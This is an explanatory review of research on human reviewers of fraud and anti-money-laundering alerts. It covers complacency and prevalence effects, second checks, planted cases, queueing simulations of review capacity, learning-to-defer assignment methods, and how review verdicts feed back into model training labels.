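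The prevalence effect could also explain the result. People working alone had 24 defects to find in every 80 boards, but people working after the robot had no unmarked defects to find in the first 240 boards and only five in the last 80. The experiment can't separate the effect of misplaced trust from the effect of unmarked defects being rare. In a bank the two would occur together, because good software leaves few mistakes for reviewers to find.

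*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about complacency. Complacency is most likely where the software performs best. The analysts who confirmed 89% of a money-mule model's alerts had good reason to expect the next alert to be right, which could make it harder to notice the one in nine that was wrong. In the 2026 experiment, loan officers made better decisions after being encouraged to question an AI's advice, which suggests that instructions can help even with decisions that take longer than a glance.

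### When a colleague checks too

A second check may add less than expected if people make less effort because someone else is doing the same work, an effect psychologists call social loafing. In a 2018 experiment, Cymek had people monitor an automated chemical plant alone or in pairs working at the same time. Cymek (2024) reports in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that loafing in one such experiment cancelled the benefit of the second person. Pairs together did not verify significantly more of the machine's decisions than one person did alone.

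Bank reviewers usually check one after the other, so Cymek's 2024 experiments are closer to their work. Participants searched 320 noisy images for the letter E while ignoring the letter F, as a stand-in for reading mammograms. About one image in ten contained a target. Some participants worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second member of a pair.

In one experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector couldn't see the first inspector's marks. In the other, with 57 people, the second inspector saw scripted marks presented as the first inspector's. The marks were all correct in the first three quarters of the task and absent in the last quarter, where the second inspector had nine targets to find unaided.

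| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, marks hidden | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Targets found in last quarter, marks shown earlier | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| False alarms per 320 images, marks shown | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Seconds per image, marks shown | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |

With the marks hidden, Cymek found no sign of loafing. Two people who performed like the solo inspectors and made independent mistakes would together have found about 64% of the targets, and the pairs found more. But the members of the pairs also did slightly better individually than the solo inspectors, perhaps by chance. If their mistakes were independent, their individual rates of 50% and 46% would give a combined rate of 73%, which is almost exactly what the pairs achieved. The pairs' false alarms rose from 1.6 to 3.0.

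With the marks shown, the second inspectors spent significantly less time than the first, but not significantly less than people working alone. They also made far fewer false alarms than either group. They seem to have become reluctant to add suspicions of their own, which would be a serious drawback in a second check of closed alerts, where the reviewer's whole job is to raise suspicions that the first reviewer did not.

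Cymek concludes that neither method was clearly better for the pair as a whole. However, Cymek created the pairs by combining the results of people who had worked separately, and the second inspectors saw scripted marks instead of their partner's real ones. The scripted marks contained no false alarms, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second person would reject a wrong escalation or simply agree with it.

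Other studies give some support for hiding the verdict. Cymek cites a mammography study in which hiding it led to marginally more cancers being detected and slightly more false alarms. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), people checked the quality of chemicals while doing other tasks. The second person checked much less after seeing a reliable partner's decisions, but not when those decisions were hidden.

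A document-checking experiment that Cymek also describes is probably the closest to alert review. The second person spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already checked it, but not when the colleague was less reliable. A bank might therefore get the least from second checks of its best reviewers' work, where the second person expects to find nothing.

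Even two people who try equally hard may miss the same cases. Wolfe and colleagues (2024) found that most misses in a basic visual search were random, and a second look can catch misses of that kind. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that people missed a target on both of two looks in 17.8% of displays that included a faint target, compared with 4.8% of displays with only conspicuous ones. A well-disguised laundering scheme is more like the faint target, so hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second won't make their judgements independent if neither recognises the scheme.

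Hiding the first reviewer's verdict looks like the better choice for a second check of closed alerts. However, the second reviewer then has to repeat the investigation instead of reading the first reviewer's notes. Repeating the work takes a few seconds for an image but could double the review time for an alert.

### Planting known cases

Airports insert fake threats into X-ray images to keep screeners used to seeing threats. A bank could do the same by adding old or invented laundering cases to the queue.

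*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect in 2007, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, and that only bursts of frequent targets helped. According to Chen and Howe, volunteers searched 1,000 images, 2% of which contained a target, with ten bursts of 40 images mixed in. Half the images in each burst contained a target, and volunteers got feedback only during the bursts. They then missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they made more false alarms. A minimum review time for each alert looks less promising, since forcing people to slow down didn't help.

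Later tests on cell-sample readers and baggage screeners also found that bursts made people more willing to report a target, and in those tests people also became better at telling targets from non-targets. The effect wears off within a few dozen images. A few dozen alerts at ten minutes each take about a day to review, but nobody knows whether the effect fades with the number of cases or with time.

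The type of planted case matters. In the 2007 experiments, adding common tools helped people find a rare tool, but adding water bottles didn't help them find a gun. Planting simple money-mule cases might therefore not help reviewers notice false invoices.

Chen and Howe tested whether planted cases are a better use of time than a second reader. In one arrangement, two volunteers examined every image. In the other, one volunteer examined each image and spent the time saved on extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. Volunteers knew about the extra images and got feedback on them. In both arrangements, additional volunteers reviewed some of the answers.

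In the first experiment, the odds were about nine to one that planted cases increased the share of real targets found, and six to one that they also increased false alarms. Volunteers took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear, up from 13.5. In a second experiment with more realistic tumours, participants again found more targets and raised more false alarms, but their ability to tell images with tumours from clear ones changed little. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial.

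Planting cases would be a lot of work for a bank as well. In the million-transaction example, the bank would have to add about 14,900 planted cases to its 20,780 alerts to raise the share of illicit cases from 3.8% to 44%. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 2,483 hours, compared with 3,197 hours for a second check of every closed alert. If planted cases only make reviewers escalate more readily, the bank could get the same effect with less work by changing its instructions.

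Breaks are cheaper, but there is little evidence on how much they help. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) examined the rule that limited US airport screeners to 30 minutes at a time at the X-ray machine. They couldn't establish where the limit came from and set out a way to test it, so the rule itself is not evidence that breaks do or don't reduce misses or false alarms.

Planted cases are more useful for measuring errors than for preventing them, and Evans and colleagues suggest using them for measurement. If a bank planted 100 illicit cases and its reviewers caught 75, it could estimate their sensitivity on such cases to within about nine percentage points. A random audit would have to cover about 10,000 closed alerts from the same example to include 100 illicit cases.

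A convincing fake customer is harder to make than a fake patient record, because the reviewer may search the web for the customer's company or ask the branch about the account. The bank would also have to stop the case before it became a real report. Evans and colleagues did this by waiting until a radiologist tried to enter a final abnormal result, then revealing that the record was fake.

Known cases are also likely to be easier than the ones a bank has missed, because somebody has already caught them. Evans and colleagues partly avoided this by including cancers that radiologists had overlooked on an earlier mammogram but could see in hindsight. A bank could likewise include accounts that its reviewers had cleared but the police later showed to be criminal.

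## Simulations of limited review capacity

Reviewers can only stop a crime if they open the alert in time. Halving a real team to see how many alerts go unread would be expensive and risky, so researchers simulate the cut instead. They usually model the payments on real data, but they have to invent most of the reviewers' behavior.

### How many reviewers a threshold requires

The number of reviewers a firm needs on a given day is:

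reviewers = (alerts per day × minutes per alert) ÷ (60 × productive hours per reviewer)

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) estimates how many reviewers would be needed to check alerts on payments made through mobile phone wallets. The estimate assumes 5 million transactions a day, 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift, all of which the paper describes as hypothetical. The paper's model flags 0.51 of every 10,000 transactions, or 255 a day. Reviewing these would take 85 hours and require 14.2 reviewers. A simple set of rules flags about 533,000 transactions a day, which would require almost 30,000 reviewers.

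The rules are a weak comparison because they flag every unusually large payment and every payment between banks in different countries. However, of the roughly 1,700 laundering transactions in the simulated test data, the rules flagged 525 (31%) and the model flagged only 64 (3.8%). About 89% of the model's alerts were correct, so its reviewers would spend little time on false alerts, but they would not see 96% of the laundering.

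The figure of 14.2 reviewers also covers only the highest of the model's four score bands. Nahimana and Gaba want reviewers to work through the next band every day as well, which adds about three alerts per 10,000 transactions. At 20 minutes per alert, covering both bands would take 97 reviewers. To catch 14% of the laundering, the firm would have to review the highest-scoring 1% of transactions, which would take about 2,800 reviewers.

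### Why a busy queue grows so fast

Nahimana and Gaba conclude that 12 to 14 reviewers could handle the 255 daily alerts. But 14 reviewers finish only 252 a day, so the backlog would grow by about 1,100 alerts a year. With 12 reviewers, it would grow by about 14,000.

Even a team with slightly more capacity than it needs will have long waits, because alerts arrive unevenly. When few arrive, reviewers can't save their idle time for later. When many arrive, a queue forms, and the team can only clear it with its spare capacity. For a single reviewer, if alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely, the standard formula from queueing theory is:

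average wait = average review time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is utilisation, the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. If reviews take 20 minutes on average, an alert waits 80 minutes at 80% utilisation, three hours at 90%, and over six hours at 95%. An increase of only 19% in alerts raises utilisation from 80% to 95% and makes the wait almost five times as long. Larger teams have shorter waits at the same utilisation, since any free reviewer can take the next alert, but their waits also rise steeply near 100%.

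In money-laundering monitoring, unreviewed alerts build up into a backlog, and regulators have penalised banks for such backlogs. In payment-fraud monitoring, the customer is waiting, so an alert that no one reviews in time is usually decided automatically.

### A simulator of Brazil's instant payments

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, which handles about 5.9 billion transfers a month. A Pix transfer settles in seconds, and the sender's bank can't reverse it. If the customer reports fraud, the receiving bank blocks whatever is left in the recipient's account, but by then the fraudsters have usually moved the money. In 2025 this procedure returned only 9% of the money in accepted claims.

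The simulated system therefore has to act before a payment settles. A model scores each payment, and the system can do one of three things:

- Pass the payment, which settles it at once.
- Hold it for review, for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If no reviewer decides in time, the payment settles.
- Block it without review.

The time limits come from Brazilian rules. Zeimarani and colleagues had no public data on reviewers, so they assumed that a review takes a median of six minutes and that reviewers wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate payments they see. They also assumed how often reviewers stop each type of fraud:

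| Type of fraud | Share of frauds | Chance that a reviewer stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Tricking the victim into paying | 63% | 55% |
| Taking over the victim's account | 21% | 85% |
| Asking for a refund of a supposedly mistaken payment | 8% | 50% |
| Replacing a shop's QR code | 8% | 60% |

Account takeovers are easier to spot than payments that a tricked victim authorises personally, because a takeover payment may come from an unfamiliar device. With this mix of frauds, reviewers stop about 61% of those they see.

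The main comparison is between a fixed rule and a queue-aware rule. The fixed rule holds payments above one score and blocks those above a higher score, regardless of the queue. The queue-aware rule never blocks payments automatically, and it raises the score required for a hold as the queue grows. This is similar to narrowing a review band by raising the cost of a review until the queue fits review capacity, except that the queue-aware rule adjusts continuously.

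Each run simulates about 1.1 million accounts and tests the fixed and queue-aware rules over 20 days, in which victims send fraudsters about R$3.25 million. Both rules face the same payments, which makes small differences easier to detect. With no controls, victims permanently lose 78.5% of the money. With six reviewers, who are busy about 80% of the time, victims lose 12% under the fixed rule and 22% under the queue-aware rule. The fixed rule does better because it stops the most suspicious payments without using review time.

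### Matching shifts to arrivals

In the simulation with six reviewers, more people are on duty at busy times of day. With these shifts, 2% of the fixed rule's alerts expired before anyone decided on them, and victims' losses were 12%. When Zeimarani and colleagues spread the same number of hours evenly over the day, 52% of the alerts expired and losses were 27%.

Average utilisation is the same under both rosters, but with even staffing, alerts arrive during the day faster than reviewers can handle them. The spare reviewers at night can't help because the daytime payments have already settled. A bank with 30 days to file a report could let its night staff catch up, so it would benefit much less from changing the roster.

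A completely flat roster is also a poor baseline. Most fraud teams presumably already schedule more people at busy times, so they have less to gain than these figures suggest.

### Halving the team

With three reviewers instead of six, 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expire, and the share of the money that victims lose rises from 12% to 32%. Under the queue-aware rule, 12% of alerts expire and the share lost rises from 22% to 31%, about the same as under the fixed rule.

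Zeimarani and colleagues also simulated teams of four and five reviewers. The table uses the first 10 of their 20 simulated worlds, so its figures for three and six reviewers differ slightly from those above.

| Reviewers | Alerts expired, fixed rule | Alerts expired, queue-aware rule | Money lost, fixed rule | Money lost, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 1% | 13.1% | 22.0% |
| 5 | 19% | 1% | 18.1% | 22.4% |
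| 4 | 59% | 3% | 29.0% | 24.4% |
| 3 | 77% | 12% | 34.1% | 31.9% |

Losing one reviewer out of six raises the share of expired alerts almost tenfold under the fixed rule, and losing a second triples that higher share. Queueing theory predicts this steep rise near full utilisation.

More alerts expire than the shortage of staff alone would explain. Zeimarani and colleagues set the alert volume to keep about five reviewers busy, so three should have time for about 60% of the alerts. But the team reviews the oldest alerts first, so when the queue is long, an alert probably reaches a reviewer only a few minutes before it expires, and the payment may settle before the review ends. Reviewing the newest or highest-scoring alerts first might waste less time, but Zeimarani and colleagues didn't simulate this.

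With four reviewers, the queue-aware rule seemed to do better than the fixed rule by 4.6 percentage points. Zeimarani and colleagues had looked at several team sizes, which makes a chance result more likely, so they repeated the test on ten other simulated worlds. They decided beforehand to count the result as confirmed only if the whole 95% interval favoured the queue-aware rule. The new difference was 1.7 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 5.1, so they did not confirm that the queue-aware rule was better. It is much more certain that the fixed rule lost its advantage. Halving the team changed the difference between the rules by 10.6 points in favour of the queue-aware rule, and the change was in the same direction in all 20 worlds.

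The two rules look equal at half capacity partly because every bank in the simulation uses the same rule. If a victim's payment gets through, the system has another chance to stop the money when the fraudster tries to forward it. With three reviewers, the fixed rule stops 24% of the money at the victim's own payment, while the queue-aware rule stops 40%. The fixed rule makes up the difference by stopping more of the forwarded payments. A single bank couldn't count on other banks to stop those payments, so a bank with too few reviewers should probably prefer the queue-aware rule.

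The fixed rule also differs from the other rule in two ways: it does not adjust to the queue, and it blocks some payments automatically. A rule that blocked the payments with the highest scores and adjusted to the queue might beat both, but Zeimarani and colleagues leave the search for the best rule to a later paper.

### More fraud and weaker scores

A firm can also run out of review capacity because fraud increases. When Zeimarani and colleagues simulated five times as much fraud without changing the team or the thresholds, each rule stopped only 9–16% of the money before it settled, and losses rose to between 37% and 59%.

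The simulations also added random noise to the fraud scores. The ranking score (AUC) was 0.94 without noise, and the table shows the results as it fell. Total cost, given as a share of the money victims sent, is the money lost and, for each wrongful refusal, an assumed harm of R$50 plus 2% of the payment.

| AUC | Total cost, fixed rule | Total cost, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 13% | 22% |
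| 0.90 | 21% | 34% |
| 0.87 | 33% | 75% |
| 0.82 | 61% | 76% |
| 0.70 | 781% | 75% |

The fixed rule fails at the weakest score, where so many payments have the maximum score that it blocks about 423,000 legitimate payments in 20 days. The queue-aware rule fails earlier because its threshold can't rise above 0.999. Once enough payments score higher than that, it holds all of them however long the queue is, and about 99% of its alerts expire. A version that holds only the top-ranked share of payments keeps working down to an AUC of 0.82.

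Zeimarani and colleagues describe doing nothing as the best policy at the weakest score, with a cost of 78%. In their results, the queue-aware rule had a slightly lower cost but stopped almost no victims' payments.

AUC can also be a poor guide to how well a model will work with a small team, because it measures the ranking of all payments and reviewers see only those at the very top. Removing information about the receiving account raised AUC to 0.99, but the share of the fixed rule's alerts that were victims' payments fell from 6.3% to 2.8%, and losses rose.

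### Choosing who reviews each alert

The simulated Pix reviewers are interchangeable, but real reviewers may be good at different cases. In learning to defer, a model either settles a case automatically or assigns it to a particular reviewer. It estimates how likely the machine and each reviewer are to be right, then chooses the one with the best chance. An older method, rejection learning, sends people the cases in which the machine's confidence is low, without considering whether people would do better.

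The simplest form of learning to defer ignores capacity. If one reviewer is better than everyone else at everything, that reviewer gets every alert. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, propose a method called DeCCaF that limits how many alerts each reviewer can receive. It has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that an alert is fraud.
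2. A second model estimates the probability that each reviewer would judge the alert correctly. It learns from past alerts and needs only one reviewer's decision on each.
3. A solver takes a batch of alerts, such as one day's, and assigns all of them together.

For alert *i* and decision-maker *a*, let *P*ᵢₐ be the estimated probability of a correct decision, and let *A*ᵢₐ be 1 if *a* gets the alert and 0 otherwise. The solver looks for the assignment with the largest total Σ *P*ᵢₐ*A*ᵢₐ, where every alert goes to exactly one decision-maker and every reviewer gets the number of alerts set for that day. (The paper prints the formula as a minimum, but the text describes a maximum.)

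Assigning a batch of alerts together can produce substantially more correct decisions than assigning each alert separately to the reviewer who is best at it. Suppose that Ana and Ben can each take one alert. Ana has a 90% chance of being right about the first and 80% about the second, while Ben has 85% and 55%. Giving Ana the first alert because she is better at it leaves Ben with the second, for an expected 1.45 correct decisions. Swapping the alerts raises this to 1.65, so Ana should take the second, where her advantage over Ben is 25 percentage points, compared with 5 on the first.

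Missing a fraud costs more than refusing an honest customer. To account for this, Alves and colleagues train DeCCaF's two models with each past case weighted by the cost of getting it wrong. In their main setting, a missed fraud costs about 17.5 times as much as a wrongful refusal.

### Nine simulated analysts

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications generated from real ones. About 1.1% of the applications were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications for nine simulated analysts, who had different strengths and weaknesses. The researchers simulated each analyst's decision by flipping the correct answer with a probability that depended on the application's details and the alert model's score. The nine analysts and the classifier each decided about a tenth of the alerts.

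The table shows the average cost of mistakes per 100 alerts in the main setting, with a missed fraud counted as 1. The columns differ in how many legitimate applications the alert model flagged.

| Who decides | 5% flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, all alerts refused | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and classifier, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Analysts and classifier, one model per analyst | 3.63 | 3.55 |
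| Analysts and classifier, DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

In the fourth row, each analyst has a separate model that predicts their accuracy, and each alert goes to the analyst with the highest predicted accuracy who still has capacity. DeCCaF uses one model for the whole team, which helps when there are few past decisions per analyst. Its cost was 15% lower than that of random assignment in the first column and 9% lower in the second. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% across six settings with different costs and alert volumes.

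DeCCaF's benefit varied by setting. In the setting with fewer alerts and the lowest penalty for wrongful refusals, it beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 runs. When the penalty was this low, its predictions of which analyst would be right were worse than chance at both alert volumes.

The test included only simulated analysts who were better on average than refusing every alert, so it can't show whether human review is worthwhile. It does show that the choice of analyst can matter, if real analysts differ as much and as predictably as the simulated ones.

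Assigning alerts this way could also make good reviewers look bad, because the most skilled reviewer's error rate will rise relative to everyone else's if they get the hardest cases. Alves and colleagues suggest giving each reviewer some alerts at random, which would allow a fair comparison and provide data for retraining the models.

### When random assignment wins

An earlier test had the opposite result. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of decisions by 50 simulated analysts on applications of the same kind. The system refused the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next highest to analysts until they reached capacity, and accepted the rest. The test compared three ways of distributing applications to the analysts. Each range below covers 16 combinations of batch size, capacity and absences.

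| Method | Total cost of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 918 |
| Analysts chosen at random | 746–768 |
| Best available analyst for each case in turn | 773–790 |
| Best assignment for the whole batch | 765–789 |

All three methods did better than the model alone, but random assignment did better than the two based on predicting who would be right. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few frauds for these two methods to learn which analysts would miss them. A team of 50 also leaves fewer past decisions per analyst than a team of nine, and in the later DeCCaF experiments, DeCCaF's costs rose when it had less training data.

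Assigning the whole batch by predicted skill beat random assignment in teams where every analyst relied on only a few facts, closely followed the model's score, or was biased against older applicants. Such analysts are easier to predict. Predicting skill also made the mixed team somewhat fairer. When analysts could take half of each batch, older customers were wrongly refused about 3.4 times as often as younger ones under random assignment, and about 2.8 times as often when the system optimised the whole batch.

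Few banks have as much information about their reviewers as these methods require. The researchers knew the true answer for every past application. A model trained on a bank's own money-laundering verdicts could learn which reviewers agree with their colleagues, but not which ones were right.

The predictions can also go out of date. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that learning to defer performs poorly when the data change, and proposes switching to a different way of assigning cases when the model becomes less certain. Fraudsters change their methods often, so a bank would probably need something similar.

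### Reviewers who get tired

DeCCaF assumes that a reviewer's 50th alert of the day gets the same attention as the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop this assumption. In their method, FALCON, accuracy depends on how many cases the person has already handled. It first rises as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve:

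accuracy after warm-up = *b* + (*p* − *b*) ÷ (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *m*)))

Here *n* is the number of cases handled, *p* is peak accuracy, *b* is the accuracy of an exhausted person, *m* is the point at which accuracy falls fastest, and *k* sets how sudden the fall is. In a session of 100 cases, one example curve starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% after five cases, then falls to about 96% after 20 cases and 73% after 60.

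Each case sent to the reviewer makes the reviewer's later decisions less accurate, so FALCON has to consider the rest of the session when it assigns a case. It learns to do this by trial and error over many simulated sessions. Its inputs are the current case and the number of cases the reviewer has handled, and it receives a reward for each correct decision. A penalty keeps the share of cases sent to the reviewer close to a target. Late in a session, FALCON may leave a hard case to the machine that it would have sent to the same reviewer earlier.

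FALCON was more accurate than four other methods on four sets of images, whatever share of cases the machine handled. The images were everyday photos, pictures labelled by emotion, and microscope images of tissue and bone, so the results are weak evidence about fraud alerts. The simulation also favoured FALCON because it used the same model of human fatigue, while the other methods treat human accuracy as constant. FALCON still did best when the simulated people's accuracy stayed above 80%, so this advantage may not fully explain its results.

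The simulated people were no more likely to make mistakes on hard images than on easy ones, which is unrealistic. Their fatigue also disappeared overnight but never during a session, so the simulation can't help a bank decide when to schedule breaks.

The number of cases is also a poor way to compare fatigue across different jobs. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each alert and has six productive hours handles 18 alerts a day, which would barely lower accuracy on the example curve. But reading 18 long account histories could be more tiring than looking at 60 pictures.

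### Assumed and measured reviewers

The Pix simulator takes its payment volumes and daily patterns from central bank data. For 2025, it returned 9.6% of claimed money, close to the actual 9.0%. For February to April 2026, after the rules had changed, it returned 11.4%, compared with an actual 14.2%. These checks test only what happens to money after a payment settles, not the simulated reviewers.

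The best available check is to compare the assumptions with the retailer's fraud analysts, whose speed and accuracy Amarasinghe and colleagues measured.

| Reviewers | Time per alert | Frauds stopped | Legitimate cases wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's analysts with a score, measured | 51 s | 49% | 12% |
| Zeimarani and colleagues, assumed | 6 min (median) | 50–85% | 3% |
| Alves and colleagues (DeCCaF), simulated | Not included | 83% | 28% |
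| Nahimana and Gaba, assumed | 20 min | Not included | Not included |

The DeCCaF figures are for the main setting with fewer alerts. The tasks differ, so these figures could all be correct. For example, a Pix reviewer may have to call the customer, while the retailer's analysts mostly looked at a screen.

The Pix results depend heavily on review time. If reviews take 20% longer than assumed, six reviewers are about as overloaded as five working at the assumed speed. Under the fixed rule, 2% of alerts expired with six reviewers and 19% with five. If reviews take 50% longer, six reviewers are roughly equivalent to four, and more than half of the alerts expire. If reviewers were as fast as the retailer's analysts, one person could do the work of five, and half the team would have plenty of time.

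Reviewer accuracy matters most for the queue-aware rule, because it relies on people for every refusal. With a full team, if reviewers stopped 49% of the frauds they saw instead of about 61%, the share of money this rule stops at the victim's payment would fall from 52% to about 41%. The fixed rule would lose less, since it blocks the highest-scoring payments without review. Zeimarani and colleagues plan to test other speeds and accuracy rates but haven't published the results.

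The Pix simulation also assumes that reviewers work at the same speed and accuracy however long the queue is. Real reviewers might hurry when they see payments about to settle. Fewer alerts would then expire, but reviewers might approve more frauds, and a manager who counted only expired alerts would think the team was coping.

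## Studies of how review decisions feed back into the model

A review decision also affects later alerts, because firms train the next version of their model on past decisions. This creates a loop:

1. The model scores transactions and picks the ones people will see.
2. Reviewers decide which of those are illicit.
3. The firm stores these verdicts as labels, and counts everything else as legitimate unless somebody complains.
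4. The firm trains a new model on the labels, and the new model picks the next alerts.

In the million-transaction example, the software and the reviewers together catch 600 of the 1,000 illicit transactions. Suppose later investigation clears the 999 legitimate transactions they wrongly escalated, and nobody reports the 400 illicit ones they missed. The only illicit transactions in the bank's records are then the 600 that the system caught, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is really 60%.

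The 400 missed crimes enter the training data labelled as legitimate. They make up only 0.04% of the transactions with that label, and would do little harm if they were a random mixture. But suppose 100 of them are payments on fake invoices, a scheme that neither the software nor the reviewers detect. Every fake-invoice payment in the training data is then labelled as legitimate, so the new model may score such payments even lower than the old one did. Reviewers would see fewer of them and have less chance to correct the mistake.

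In the money laundering simulation in *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5% of the criminal payments get a confirmed label, and evasive versions of a scheme get one about half as often as standard versions. Comparing models on these labels therefore underrates a model that is unusually good at finding evasive schemes. *AMLgentex* (2025) notes that reviewers sometimes flag a transaction just to be cautious, so labels can also wrongly mark legitimate transactions as criminal.

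A model can score well in testing even when its labels are bad, as triage results on old bank data already suggested. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find thieves among 308 couriers at a simulated company. It used the company's past deactivations and confirmed theft cases as labels, and its models reached a ranking score (AUC) of 0.932 on later data. But those labels were reliable in only one direction, and the evidence needed to tell thieves from unlucky couriers was elsewhere in the company's data. The instructions had recommended the labels, so the test doesn't show that the AI would have chosen them on its own.

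In payment fraud, too, a firm doesn't learn whether a purchase it refused was fraudulent, but it can still compare two models that refuse the same share of purchases. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, suggest comparing the frauds among the purchases each model would approve. This works only where the firm knows whether those purchases were fraudulent.

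### Labels that arrive late

Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the verification delay in a working fraud system as the time from the first fraud on a card until the card was blocked. Only about 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. These figures leave out frauds that nobody noticed, so they understate how long labels take to become complete.

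The card usually stays in use during this time. Over 90% of accounts had another transaction within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% had at least three more. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built a model that also uses the payments made after the suspicious one, and it outperformed models that use only earlier payments. For instance, a payment in a foreign country looks less suspicious if the next few payments come from the same area. The model can help decide which alerts to review next, but it can't stop the first payment.

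Late labels can also make an accurate model look inaccurate. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a method that flagged 466 users of an online platform. Only 81 were known fraudsters at the time, so measured precision would have been 17%. The researchers picked 20 of the other 385 users at random and checked on them about 15 months later. The platform had deactivated all 20, and its case notes pointed to payment fraud. This result makes it very likely that at least 86% of the 385 were fraudulent, which would put the true precision at 88% or more. Training a model on the original labels would have meant treating most of the flagged users as innocent.

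### Separate models for verdicts and delayed labels

Reviewers label transactions quickly, but only those that already looked suspicious. Labels for almost all transactions arrive later, by which time fraudsters may have changed their methods. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) tested how a model should combine reviewers' labels with the delayed ones, using over 75 million online card transactions from 2013 to 2015, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent.

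In one test, investigators check the 100 most suspicious cards each day and label all recent transactions on those cards as fraudulent or genuine. The system labels all other transactions after seven days, treating them as genuine unless the cardholder has disputed them.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained two models rather than pooling all the labels to train one. They trained the first on 15 days of verdicts and the second on eight days of delayed labels, then averaged the models' fraud probabilities. The table shows the results for 2014–15.

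| Training data | Compromised cards found per 100 checked | Ranking score, all transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and delayed labels, separate models | 37 | 0.94 |
| Verdicts only | 32 | 0.87 |
| True labels for all recent transactions | 30 | 0.96 |
| Verdicts and delayed labels, one pooled model | 25 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 25 | 0.94 |

With the same number of investigators, two separate models, one of them trained on the investigators' verdicts, found 12 more compromised cards a day than a single model trained on the pooled data. Pooling did no better than ignoring the verdicts, because the system processed about 185,000 transactions a day and the verdicts on 100 cards were too few to have much influence. Averaging the two separate models gives the verdicts half of the influence.

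The third row shows a model trained as if the true label of every transaction were available immediately, which no firm could achieve. This ideal model was the best at ranking all transactions but worse at finding compromised cards than the model trained on verdicts alone. Most transactions are obviously genuine, so a model learns little from them about telling fraud from an unusual but genuine purchase. Dismissed alerts were valuable in the tests at Norway's DNB for the same reason. However, the ideal model was trained on only seven days of data, which may have worsened its results.

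Statisticians often correct a biased sample with importance weighting, which gives more weight to examples that had a low chance of selection. Here, the model trained on verdicts found 26 compromised cards per 100 with weighting and 32 without it, because the riskiest transactions had the highest chance of selection and so got the least weight. Weighting did work when Dal Pozzolo and colleagues selected transactions by amount instead of risk. It cannot make up for a type of transaction that nobody reviews.

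They also tried a delay of 15 days. A model they never updated found 23 compromised cards per 100, and one they retrained daily on delayed labels found 24. With 30 days of verdicts as well, the separate models found 38. Fresh verdicts evidently helped much more than frequent retraining on old labels.

The simulated investigators never made mistakes, because the researchers took their verdicts from the historical labels. This is a reasonable simplification for card fraud, where an investigator can ask the cardholder about the transaction, but less so for money laundering, where a reviewer can't settle a case by asking the suspect.

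### Spending some reviews on learning

A firm could use part of its review time to check transactions it knows little about, even if they are probably innocent. Choosing cases because reviewing them would help improve the model is called active learning.

Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, compared ways of choosing which transactions investigators review, using 12 million transactions over 60 days. Their baseline sent the 100 riskiest transactions to investigators each day. Other versions replaced five of these with random transactions, unusual ones, or ones that the model was unsure about. None of these versions beat the baseline, and those using random or unusual transactions did significantly worse.

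Exploration had little chance to succeed in this test. Five random reviews a day for 60 days makes 300 reviews, and with about 0.2% of transactions fraudulent, these would contain fewer than one fraud on average. Only 0.35% of the transactions that the model scored close to 50% were fraudulent, because the researchers had trained it on artificially balanced data and its scores weren't real probabilities. Exploration might still help over a longer period if a new kind of fraud appeared. Earlier work that Carcillo and colleagues cite found random sampling better at detecting changes far from the cases that are hard for a model to classify.

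Adding 1,000 random unreviewed transactions to the training data each day, all labelled genuine, raised precision among the top 100 by about 6% without requiring any reviews. Around two of the 1,000 labels would be wrong. This is the same mistake as using missed crimes as innocent examples, but it does less harm here because the wrong labels are few and random. The extra transactions also give the model examples of ordinary customers, which a training set of only suspicious transactions lacks. Precision was highest with about 4,000 added a day and fell when more were added.

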